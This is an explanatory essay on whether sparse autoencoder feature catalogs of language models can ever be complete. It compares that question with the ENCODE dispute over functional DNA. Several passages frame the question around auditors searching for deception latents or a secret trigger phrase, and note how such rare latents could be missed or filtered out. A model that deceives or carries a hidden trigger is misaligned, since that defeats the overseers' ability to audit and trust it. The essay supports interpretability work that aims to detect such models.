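| 200 | 0.0191 | 0.0693 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 0.0476 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0197 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the best reconstruction had no identifiable safety latents. An activation in this model has only 2,048 numbers, so an SAE that can use 2,000 latents at a time can reconstruct it without finding much structure. Weng and colleagues also argue that safety concepts occupy a small part of the model's space. When more latents can fire at once, fewer of them specialize in that part, because common concepts dominate training.

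An auditor who chose the SAE with the lowest error would have found no entries for violence or terrorism in a model that certainly represents both. Even the catalog from the best setting for safety concepts is hard to call complete. Its 1,160 descriptions were only moderately good at predicting when the latents fire, with an average correlation of 0.29 (1 would be perfect), and nobody knows how many safety features there were to find.

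### Splitting and combining

Some of the latents added in a larger dictionary capture new information. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest. Other added latents divide up what a smaller dictionary already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

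Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two cases by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had. Dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 had latents of both kinds. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but only some of the latents in the larger ones added new information.

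Some of the extra latents combine features that the model may represent separately. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes using three colors and three shapes. Six latents could describe any colored shape, but a larger dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination.

The sparsity penalty favors the nine. Suppose the six directions all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, so that the activation for a blue square is

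x = blue + square

A dictionary of six latents rebuilds x with two of them, blue and square, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can include a latent with the direction (blue + square)/√2, which rebuilds x alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A fixed limit on the number of active latents in an SAE also favors the combined latent, since it counts as one active latent instead of two.

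The larger catalog would have 50% more entries but would not show that the model represents color and shape separately. The difference in size grows quickly as colors and shapes are added. With 100 of each, 200 latents would be enough, but there are 10,000 combinations.

Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in a real dictionary. They trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that latents can often be split into smaller units, especially in larger dictionaries.

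This is hard to test even on artificial data. The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that SAEs learned combinations of colors and shapes instead of the true features. A commenter then analyzed the first dataset mathematically. One of the authors agreed in the comments that its true features were not the ones they had intended, which means the SAE had not really learned combined features there.

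If researchers keep enlarging the dictionary, they can eventually have one latent for every activation in the training data. Each activation would then need only one active latent, and the reconstruction would be perfect. This dictionary would only be a copy of the data, yet it would be ideal by the usual measures. Smith compares it to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory invents a separate name for every number and cannot understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

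### Entries with hidden exceptions

The same saving can make an existing entry wrong. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies latents that seem to track a general property but fail to fire in some cases where it is present. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which might not fire on "short" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word whose direction already includes "starts with S".

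An auditor reading the passages that activate the general latent would see nothing wrong with its label. If the same thing happened to a latent for deception, it might fire on most kinds of deception but not on insurance fraud, because insurance fraud has its own latent. To rely on the entry for the general latent, the auditor would have to find all the specific latents that had absorbed part of it.

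Newer designs reduce this problem. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and trains the smaller groups to reconstruct activations without the rest, which encourages general latents to remain general. Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma-2-2B this reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while the variance explained fell by two percentage points.

Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty calculated over many tokens together. For each latent, they square its strengths on all the tokens, add the squares and take the square root. If a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 tokens, the penalty for a single latent that covers all of them is √100, or 10. For two latents that cover 50 each, the total is 2√50, or about 14. The standard penalty would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't discourage splitting the concept. The new penalty applies mainly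 to latents with similar directions, because otherwise it would also encourage merging unrelated concepts.

These designs favor broader entries, but they do not establish how broad an entry should be. One latent for San Francisco may be enough to study how a model answers questions about California, while studying how it gives directions to a particular neighborhood may require all eleven. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that every SAE design depends on assumptions about how a model encodes concepts. Switching designs can therefore reveal new concepts or hide ones the first design found.

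An SAE's training goal also affects what it catalogs. In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction along which activations varied a lot. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's later computation and output, used two. Most of the ordinary SAE's latents for that cluster made little difference to what the model did.

### Different lists from the same model

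Even with the same design, size and data, a second training run can produce a different catalog. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one as closely as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both very similar to those of its match. The shared portion was 42 percent on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents per SAE, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

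Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest latent in the other run responded to something unrelated. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other dictionary. An auditor with only one of these catalogs would miss many interpretable entries that another run would find.

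On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionaries grew. If the model had one fixed list of features and each SAE found a random part of it, the shared fraction should have grown instead, because larger SAEs would find more of the list. A fixed list is still possible, since larger SAEs may also be harder to train and may add more arbitrary splits and combinations, which would reduce the overlap. But the result means that researchers cannot use the overlap to estimate the length of the list, the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice.

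Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average was about 75 percent of runs. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

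Although the unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Two SAEs may learn different directions within a region that both cover, just as two people can describe positions on the same field using different pairs of axes. If so, a catalog might reliably list such regions even though it could not list the individual features inside them.

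Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This is a practical way to get a more stable catalog, but a poor filter for an auditor looking for rare dangers. Unstable latents matter little on average partly because they seldom fire, and a latent for a secret trigger phrase would also seldom fire, so the filter could remove it.

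### What the 2026 repairs achieve

Some of the instability comes from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had nearly as good reconstruction as the larger run. But only 2 percent of its latents closely matched those from the larger run, and with 50 million tokens only 29 percent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that more training data would not change the latents much.

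Other repairs change how the SAE works. In Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, the encoder weights wᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ of each latent always satisfy

wᵢ · dᵢ = 1

This change ties the direction that the SAE uses to detect a latent more closely to the one it uses to rebuild the activation. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, it almost eliminated dead latents, and separate runs produced more similar dictionaries in stability tests.

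Even a stable dictionary does not always determine which features are active. In the triangle example, a dictionary of three overlapping directions allowed several codes for the same activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some SAE dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same input. Two auditors could then agree on every entry in the catalog but disagree about which entries were active when the model gave a particular answer.

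They also prove that the codes become nearly unique if the reconstruction is good, the data are varied enough, and the latents in any two codes that actually occur are nearly at right angles to one another. Their new design encourages such angles, lets latents have negative strengths, and computes the code in several steps.

Nelson and colleagues first tested their new design on artificial data made from 4,096 known directions. Of the latents active in at least one of two runs, 99.7 percent were active in both, compared with 11.3 percent for a standard SAE. But on activations from Pythia 160M, the figure was only 37.5 percent, slightly below the standard SAE's 39.8 percent, even though the new design had the best reconstruction. A simpler version that only allowed negative strengths reached 63.1 percent. They suspect the main remaining obstacle is the difficulty of training the full design.

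Even if researchers overcame that obstacle and every run produced the same catalog, the catalog could be wrong. An SAE that learned the nine colored shapes every time, for example, would be perfectly stable. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for finding a model's true concepts, and they point out that researchers cannot check the other requirements without knowing what those concepts are.

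### The unexplained remainder

Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is still part of the model's computation, but it has no description. Researchers who study circuits often calculate this remainder, e = x − x̂, and add it back so that the model behaves as it did without the SAE. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. On its test prompts, the remainder held 6 percent of the variance at the first layer and 53 percent at layer 22.

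Leask and colleagues' experiment shows that some of the remainder is information for which a small dictionary has no latent. Some is shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, and Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage does significant harm. Some may come from circles and other structures that straight directions fit badly. A larger dictionary would help with the missing information but not necessarily with the other two, and the size of the remainder does not show which is responsible.

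The amount of unexplained variance is also a poor guide to danger, because a feature's contribution to variance depends on how often the feature appears. A feature that appears on one token in a million, and is then as large as a typical activation, contributes about a millionth of the total variance. An SAE that explained 99.9 percent of the variance could miss a thousand such features. The rise in the model's average loss also depends on how often a feature appears. A large unexplained remainder may also contain variation that the model never uses.

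### Complete relative to what?

"Complete" has a definite meaning once someone specifies what the catalog should cover. Researchers can check whether it has an entry for every London borough, or whether its reconstructions preserve a model's performance on a particular set of texts within a stated margin. With enough training runs, they might be able to show that a given method has stopped finding new latents. A list of neurons is complete because the model's design fixes how many there are. Researchers could also agree on a standard reference atlas, which would at least let everyone use the same entries.

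An auditor who wants to prove that a model never deceives needs a list of every feature that the model could use on any input. Researchers have no definition of a feature that would give that list a definite length. The definition would have to settle, for example, whether San Francisco counts as one feature or eleven, and whether a blue square counts as one or two. Researchers would also need a way to detect missing features. Reconstruction error cannot show that rare features are missing, and separate runs can agree even when they all miss the same feature.

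Better SAEs may bring such a definition closer, for example if different designs began to produce the same entries at every size, but the results so far mostly suggest otherwise. Until that changes, an auditor who calls a catalog complete should also state which layers, texts and concepts the claim covers, and how rare a concept can be before the catalog is likely to miss it.

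## The dispute over functional DNA

Even a complete genome sequence does not show which of its letters matter. In 2003 the US National Human Genome Research Institute started the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project to find all the functional parts of the human genome. *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* describes a pilot phase that covered 1 percent of the genome and an expansion to the rest in 2007. In September 2012 the project's researchers announced that they had assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome. Most estimates of the share that natural selection has preserved were below 10 percent. Biologists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the two figures conflict and what "functional" should mean.

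### What ENCODE measured

ENCODE looked for signs of activity in living cells. By the count in National Geographic's *ENCODE*, 442 scientists applied 24 types of experiment to 147 types of cell. Most of the experiments looked for one of four things:

- **Transcription.** Cells copy stretches of DNA into RNA, a related molecule that can carry the instructions for a protein. Researchers collect the RNA, sequence it and work out which DNA it came from.
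- **Accessibility.** Cells keep most of their DNA tightly packed. An enzyme cuts it where it lies open, which is often where regulatory proteins are at work.
- **Protein binding.** Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and help turn genes on or off. Researchers use an antibody to pull out one such protein along with the DNA attached to it.
- **Chemical marks.** DNA winds around proteins called histones, and cells add chemical tags to both. Some tags are typical of active genes and others of silenced ones.

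In the project's main paper, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a defined product or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A stretch counted toward the total if a single kind of event turned up in a single cell type. The total was 80.4 percent, but the paper also gave much lower figures for narrower definitions:

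| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE element | 80.4% |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with chemical marks on its histones | 56.1% |
| Any element except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open DNA or a region where a transcription factor binds | 19.4% |
| The precise spots where proteins seem to touch the DNA | 8.5% |
| Sequence that codes for protein | 1.2% |

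RNA contributed the most, largely because a cell usually copies a whole gene into RNA before cutting out long stretches called introns. Protein-coding genes span about a third of the genome, measured from each gene's first instruction for a protein to its last, although the instructions themselves take up only 1.2 percent. An intron counts as functional under ENCODE's definition because the cell copies it, even if the cell then discards it.

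The total also depends on how many experiments researchers run. The 2012 results combined 1,640 datasets. If each had marked just 0.1 percent of the genome, at random and independently of the others, together they would have covered

1 − 0.999¹⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent. Real signals cluster, and the consortium required them to be reproducible, so this is not how the actual figure came about. But it shows how quickly a total can grow when one event in one cell type is enough. The consortium had tested only 119 of about 1,800 known transcription factors and related proteins, and under the same definition further experiments could only raise the percentage.

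The consortium also offered a more cautious minimum. The precise binding spots it had found covered 8.5 percent of the genome. Assuming these were about half of all such spots, it doubled the figure to 17 percent, then added 2.9 percent for the parts of protein-coding genes that remain after cells cut out the introns. The total was about 20 percent, with "the likely figure significantly higher".

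### The announcement

The public heard mostly about the 80 percent. *Junk or functional DNA* (Germain, Ratti and Boem, 2014) collects some of the coverage of the project's 30 papers, which were all published at once. *The Washington Post* said the new analysis had "debunked" the concept of junk DNA, meaning DNA that does nothing useful for the organism. *The New York Times* called the supposed junk "active and needed". Neither description follows from the project's definition, because a cell can be active at a stretch of DNA it does not need.

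Journalists shared responsibility with the project itself. In *The ENCODE project* (2013), Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, blamed its publicity for a misleading story in which "all the textbooks are wrong". He thought neither this story nor the angry reaction to it did justice to the results. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, had acknowledged on the day of the release that the functional share depends on how strictly "functional" is defined. He soon added, in *Response on ENCODE reaction* (2012), that "with hindsight, we could have used different terminology".

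### The critics' case

The best-known critiques came in 2013 from Eddy, the biochemist Ford Doolittle, and the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues. They accepted most of the measurements but objected to treating activity as function. Enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, typically have certain histone marks, but a stretch with those marks is not necessarily a working enhancer. Graur and colleagues pointed out that by ENCODE's standard the whole genome is functional, because cells reproducibly copy all of it before they divide.

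They preferred to look for DNA that evolution has preserved. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but those that damage something important tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Biologists call this purifying selection. Important DNA therefore changes more slowly than DNA whose exact sequence doesn't matter, and researchers can find it by comparing species. ENCODE's own paper cited estimates that purifying selection acts on 3 to 8 percent of the genome. Science News' *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic* quotes Graur and colleagues as writing that most such comparisons put the functional share below 15 percent.

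A second argument is based on the mutation rate. Each child has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent carries. If 80 percent of the genome depended on its exact sequence, about 56 of these mutations would land in that portion in every generation. If only 10 percent did, about seven would. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports that models of this kind imply that at least 85 to 90 percent of the genome cannot be critical to health, because humans would otherwise have died out. The limit depends on how harmful the typical mutation is and how the effects of several mutations combine.

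The third argument is based on genome size. Eddy (2012), in *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE*, notes that genome sizes vary more than 100,000-fold among organisms whose cells have a nucleus, with little relation to how complex the organisms seem. Some single-celled amoebae have genomes about 100 times larger than ours. If nearly all DNA were necessary, these amoebae would need far more of it than people do.

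Doolittle turned this comparison into a thought experiment, which the biochemist Larry Moran quotes in *On the importance of controls* (2020), a post on his blog Sandwalk. Suppose that researchers ran ENCODE's assays on a pufferfish, which has a small genome, and a lungfish, which has an enormous one. If they found about the same number of functional elements in both, most of the lungfish's extra DNA would contain none, and a genome could evidently contain a great deal of junk. If the number instead rose with the size of the genome, however simple the animal, that would suggest that such elements appear wherever there is more DNA. Doolittle thought that neither result would justify giving up the idea of junk.

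To tell from comparisons between species whether a stretch of DNA has changed slowly, researchers need to know how fast DNA changes without selection. They often estimate this rate from old transposons, pieces of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, call this circular, because it assumes that those sequences have no function. If some of them do, the estimated rate is too low and researchers will overlook other functional DNA. Mattick and Dinger also argue that regulatory DNA can change a good deal and still work, and that some large genomes arose when organisms duplicated whole sets of chromosomes.

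A different standard of comparison gives some protection against the circularity. At certain positions in a protein-coding gene, any of the four letters yields the same protein, so selection should have little effect on which letter appears there. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a 2026 assessment of the human genome, cites studies in which much of the genome is indistinguishable from both these positions and old transposons. The point about flexible regulatory DNA still stands, because such DNA could matter to the organism yet leave little trace in a comparison of sequences.

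### Two meanings of function

Graur and Doolittle also accused ENCODE of confusing two ideas of function that philosophers had long distinguished. A part's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the part. Its causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, regardless of its history. The second idea comes from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Robert Cummins.

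Pumping blood is a function of the heart on both accounts, but they differ on the thumping sound it makes. Thumping is not a selected-effect function, because it is not why natural selection preserved hearts. It is a causal-role function if someone wants to explain the noises a body makes, since the heart helps produce them. Graur and colleagues considered this a reason to avoid the causal-role account in biology, since it would also make adding 300 grams to a person's weight a function of the heart.

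Germain and colleagues reply that biologists need to know a part's causal role before they can say why selection kept it. To claim that selection kept the heart because it pumps blood, for example, a biologist has to know what pumping contributed to the survival of animals with hearts, and that contribution is a causal role. Evolutionary history then helps pick out the roles that affected survival and reproduction. They also point out that Graur and colleagues oversimplified Cummins, who counted a part's effect as a function only if it helps explain a capacity of the cell or organism that contains the part.

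On this stricter reading, ENCODE's definition satisfies neither account. Suppose a transcription factor binds a stretch of DNA far from any gene, and nothing further happens. The stretch has a reproducible biochemical signature, but it has no selected-effect function if selection never favored the binding, and no causal-role function unless the binding contributes to something the cell does. Germain and colleagues suggest that the site might contribute by tying up a protein molecule that other sites could use, but they add that this effect may be imperceptibly small.

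### The random genome as a control

Doubts about what activity means would matter less if researchers knew how much activity to expect from DNA with no function. An experimenter who tests whether an enzyme breaks down sugar also prepares a tube without the enzyme, because some sugar may break down by itself. Eddy proposed a negative control for ENCODE and called it the Random Genome Project. Researchers would put a few million letters of random synthetic DNA into a human cell and run ENCODE's assays on it. He predicted that the cell would reproducibly copy some of the random DNA into RNA, attach proteins to it and mark its histones.

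Arithmetic makes the prediction about proteins plausible. Transcription factors recognize short patterns, and short patterns occur by chance. If the four letters were equally common, a particular six-letter pattern would occur about once in every 4⁶, or 4,096, positions, which is about 800,000 times in a genome of 3.3 billion letters. These chance copies would be in the same places in every cell, so repeating the experiment would not expose them. Reproducible results rule out measurement errors but not the noise that worried Eddy, which really occurs in the cell.

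The control would measure how often the assay marks DNA that doesn't regulate genes, and the whole interpretation depends on that rate. Suppose that 5 percent of the genome regulates genes, and that an assay detects 95 percent of that DNA but also marks 10 percent of the rest. It would mark about 14 percent of the genome, and only a third of what it marked would regulate genes. If it marked just 1 percent of the rest, five sixths of what it marked would regulate genes. Someone who sees only the marked regions can't tell which rate applies.

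Moran made the same complaint about a later study of more than 4,300 stretches of DNA that might have helped make human brains different from those of chimpanzees. In neural stem cells, 12 percent of one group of stretches and 34 percent of another increased the activity of a test gene. He objected that nobody could say how many of these were real regulatory elements without knowing how random sequences behave.

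The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), written by a member of the research team, describes an experiment with scrambled DNA. The researchers took pieces of genomic DNA, shuffled the letters in each, and placed 1,300 of the shuffled pieces next to a gene for a red fluorescent protein. Most of them changed the gene's activity. The pieces averaged only about 80 letters, and placing DNA right beside a test gene makes it unusually likely to affect that gene. Still, because most of the shuffled pieces had an effect, an effect in this test does not prove that a piece of DNA is functional.

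A later experiment came closer to Eddy's proposal and gave a more complicated result. According to NYU Langone Health's *synthetic gene helps explain mysteries transcription across species*, researchers built a large synthetic gene with the letters of a natural gene in reverse order and put it into yeast and mouse cells. Reversal keeps the mix of letters and many repetitive patterns but destroys the instructions. *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*, a commentary by Eddy (2024), reports that the yeast transcribed the reversed gene while the mouse cells repressed it.

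This counts against part of Eddy's prediction. If mammalian cells normally silence meaningless DNA, then the RNA that ENCODE found over 62 percent of the genome is harder to dismiss as something that would happen to any sequence. It still doesn't justify the 80 percent figure, because ENCODE's list of histone marks included two typical of silenced DNA, so a region could count as functional because the cell was silencing it. Random DNA is also an imperfect substitute for junk DNA. Transposons make up at least 44 percent of the human genome, and many arrived with sequences that attract the cell's copying machinery. A transposon with these sequences could produce RNA for millions of years without benefiting the organism.

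### The defense

ENCODE did have evidence that its elements were more than noise. The same short DNA pattern often occurs in many places, and the matching protein binds to only some of them. The consortium found that the bound copies had changed less over mammalian evolution, and varied less among living people, than the unbound ones. It also looked at DNA that only primates have, which can't be compared with that of other mammals. Within ENCODE's elements, newer variants of this DNA were rarer than expected, which suggests that selection has recently been removing harmful ones.

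These results show that the elements matter on average. The bound copies would look better preserved as a group even if only one in ten were important. The consortium allowed for this, concluding that selection acts on "at least some" of the primate regions and that others are probably neutral. It also tested a sample of predicted enhancers in mice and fish, and more than half were active, often in the expected tissue. That rate is good support for a list of candidates but too low for a list of established functions.

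Germain and colleagues make the best case that the project needed candidates. ENCODE's stated purpose was to help researchers understand human biology and improve health. They write that "in our society" making people healthier usually has little to do with giving them more offspring, so DNA that is not under selection often matters in medicine. A variant might affect how a patient reacts to a modern drug, or raise the risk of a disease that strikes after people have had their children. Selection could not have acted on the first variant and would have acted only weakly on the second, so a search limited to conserved DNA could miss both.

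They describe a two-step search in which researchers first record what a part does, then ask what that activity contributes to something they want to explain. For example, the protein made from the gene SF3B1 attaches to RNA and to several proteins that process RNA. Those activities gave researchers a clue to its role, which is to help cells cut introns out of RNA. Some mutations in the gene leave introns in place, and researchers have linked this to cancer. ENCODE carried out the first step for the whole genome.

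Graur and colleagues mocked the idea that the catalog narrows a search. They wrote that researchers would have to look through 3.5 billion letters without ENCODE and still 2.7 billion with it. Germain and colleagues answer that the catalog also records what kind of activity each region shows. A researcher who finds a disease-linked variant in a probable enhancer can test whether it changes the activity of nearby genes and can set aside many other explanations. This reply is convincing and doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure.

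They are less convincing when they defend the figure itself. They concede that the 80 percent "cannot strictly speaking be called functional", even in the causal-role sense, because ENCODE had completed only the first step. But they then say that this 80 percent very likely has causal roles that matter to medicine. That is a claim about how often the second step would succeed, and supporting it would require following up a representative sample of the regions or comparing them with a control. They also accept that technical corrections might reduce the 80 percent to 50 or 60, and that most of the genome may still be junk in the evolutionary sense.

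In 2014 members of the consortium, led by Manolis Kellis, responded by comparing three kinds of evidence. Genetic evidence comes from observing what happens to an organism when a stretch of DNA is changed or lost, but it can miss effects that are small or appear only in certain conditions. Evolutionary evidence can miss DNA that became important recently or matters only late in life. Biochemical evidence covers the most DNA and is the most likely to include noise. Kellis and colleagues considered the public maps more valuable than any estimate of the percentage of DNA that is functional. Moran, in Sandwalk (2014), saw this as a retreat by people "pretending that they didn't mean it after all".

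The two sides had moved closer. In *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), Kellis and colleagues agreed that the distinction between selected effects and causal roles is useful. They said that the biochemical maps contain elements of both kinds, and that variation in either can affect disease. The maps do not show which elements belong to which kind.

### What has changed since

Later phases of ENCODE use more cautious language. This was partly a return to earlier practice, since the project had promised annotations of "candidate" functional elements in its 2011 guide, a year before the 80 percent claim. By 2020, the project's definition of a functional element in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required "biochemical activities with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", so a signature alone no longer qualified. The paper's main list contains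 926,535 human "candidate cis-regulatory elements", stretches that may regulate genes on the same DNA molecule, and they cover 7.9 percent of the genome.

That is close to many estimates of how much of the genome selection preserves, but the two figures describe different DNA. Some candidates show no sign of selection, and conserved DNA includes protein-coding sequence and regions with no known activity. In 2020, *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gave conservation estimates of 3 to 15 percent. The higher figures tend to come from methods that allow for DNA whose important parts change quickly. In 2023, the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and estimated about 11 percent.

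*On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) estimates that perhaps 90 percent of our DNA makes no contribution to fitness that depends on its sequence. The paper leaves open whether some of this DNA contributes in other ways. For instance, a stretch might be useful as a spacer between two other elements, in which case only its length would matter. A catalog that records only what happens at each stretch could easily miss such a function.

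Philosophers have not settled on one definition of function. Lamm and Veigl write in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction* that there is still no consensus on what ENCODE's results imply. They also question the sharp division between evolutionary and other functions on which the debate relied. Graur still holds that most of the human genome is junk. In a comment quoted by Sandwalk (2025), he said this "has been obvious for years" and welcomed a new study of random DNA as more evidence for it.

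Biologists can agree on how to use the catalog without agreeing on what "functional" means. *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers must demonstrate a function before claiming one, and it recommends combining biochemical and evolutionary evidence. A biologist interested in drug reactions could accept that burden of proof and still start from a region with no sign of selection, because ENCODE's maps show where the region is active and suggest what to test. But activity does not show whether the cell would behave differently without the region. To find that out, the biologist has to change the DNA, just as an interpretability researcher has to change a latent.

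## How to show what a feature does

Interpretability researchers can gather three grades of evidence about a latent. They can record the text on which it fires, change it and watch the output, or trace how it acts on other latents to produce a particular behavior. Each grade supports a different claim:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on certain text | When the latent is active | Whether the model uses it |
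| Changing the latent changes the output | What that edit does | Whether the unedited model works the same way |
| The latent has a tested place in a circuit | What the latent contributes to a behavior | Whether it does the same on other inputs |

Only a latent's place in a circuit counts as what philosophers call a causal-role function, because only a circuit shows what the latent contributes to something the model can do.

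### Readable latents in untrained networks

A readability score measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires. To interpret it, researchers need to know how well latents from an untrained network score. Eddy wanted to run ENCODE's assays on random DNA for the same reason.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with random controls, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To make the controls, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on activations from both kinds of network and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. The language model then used only a description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. Latents from random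 networks scored lower than those from trained networks in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the scores overlapped in the largest model.

Repetition in the text may explain much of this. A random network computes nothing useful, but it receives the same numbers every time a word appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. One latent in an untrained Pythia fired on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Heap and colleagues also replaced each word's usual numbers with new random noise every time the word appeared in a trained model's input. Words then had no stable representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

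The paper does not conclude that trained models' latents are meaningless. In the later layers of trained networks, latents fired on a wider variety of words, and some of these broader latents still matched their descriptions well. In the random networks, the latents that were easy to describe mostly responded to a single word, a difference that an average readability score hides.

### Nearly random dictionaries

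Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. They gave each latent a random direction and allowed it to move only a limited distance from that direction during training. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept near random directions |
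|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This table shows that the usual tests barely distinguish a dictionary that is free to match the model's features from one that can match most of them only roughly. It does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because the restricted latents could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Turning it 37 degrees toward the feature raises the cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, so the match is poor but much better than chance. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58.

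An experiment on artificial data supports this reading. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features that varied widely in how often they occurred. Three of four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones.

Readability scores can still be useful for comparisons. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that their learned latents consistently scored higher than the baselines they tried, even on randomly chosen passages rather than those that activated a latent most. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866, against 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. This suggests that sparse activity makes neurons easier to describe. To learn how much of the 0.866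 depends on what the model learned, researchers would have to score an untrained copy too.

A high score supports only the claim that the description predicts when the latent fires, which can be true even of the "trainers" latent. For an auditor, it is also a claim about each label separately. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents, so if 99 percent of its labels were right, about 120,000 would still be wrong. A random sample of 1,000 labels would contain about ten mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate but not to find the other wrong labels. Checking every label for one minute would take almost 23 years of continuous work.

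The errors that matter most are wrong labels that keep an auditor from finding a latent. If 1,000 of the latents concerned deception and 1 percent of those had the wrong label, an auditor who searched the catalog for "deception" would miss ten. The number could be higher, because a label is more likely to be wrong when the concept is subtle or the latent rarely fires.

### The most active latents may not matter most

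Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer, the model has to connect Bryant to California and California to Sacramento. When the researchers removed latents one at a time, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, so an auditor who read only the ten most active would have missed the other seven.

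Statistical methods for choosing latents can go wrong in the same way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes an example from Gemma-2-9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 percent after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 latents whose activity seemed important for this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activation four times as much as removing the 23rd did. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 40.3 percent, which means this latent had been lowering it. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis to illustrate its results.

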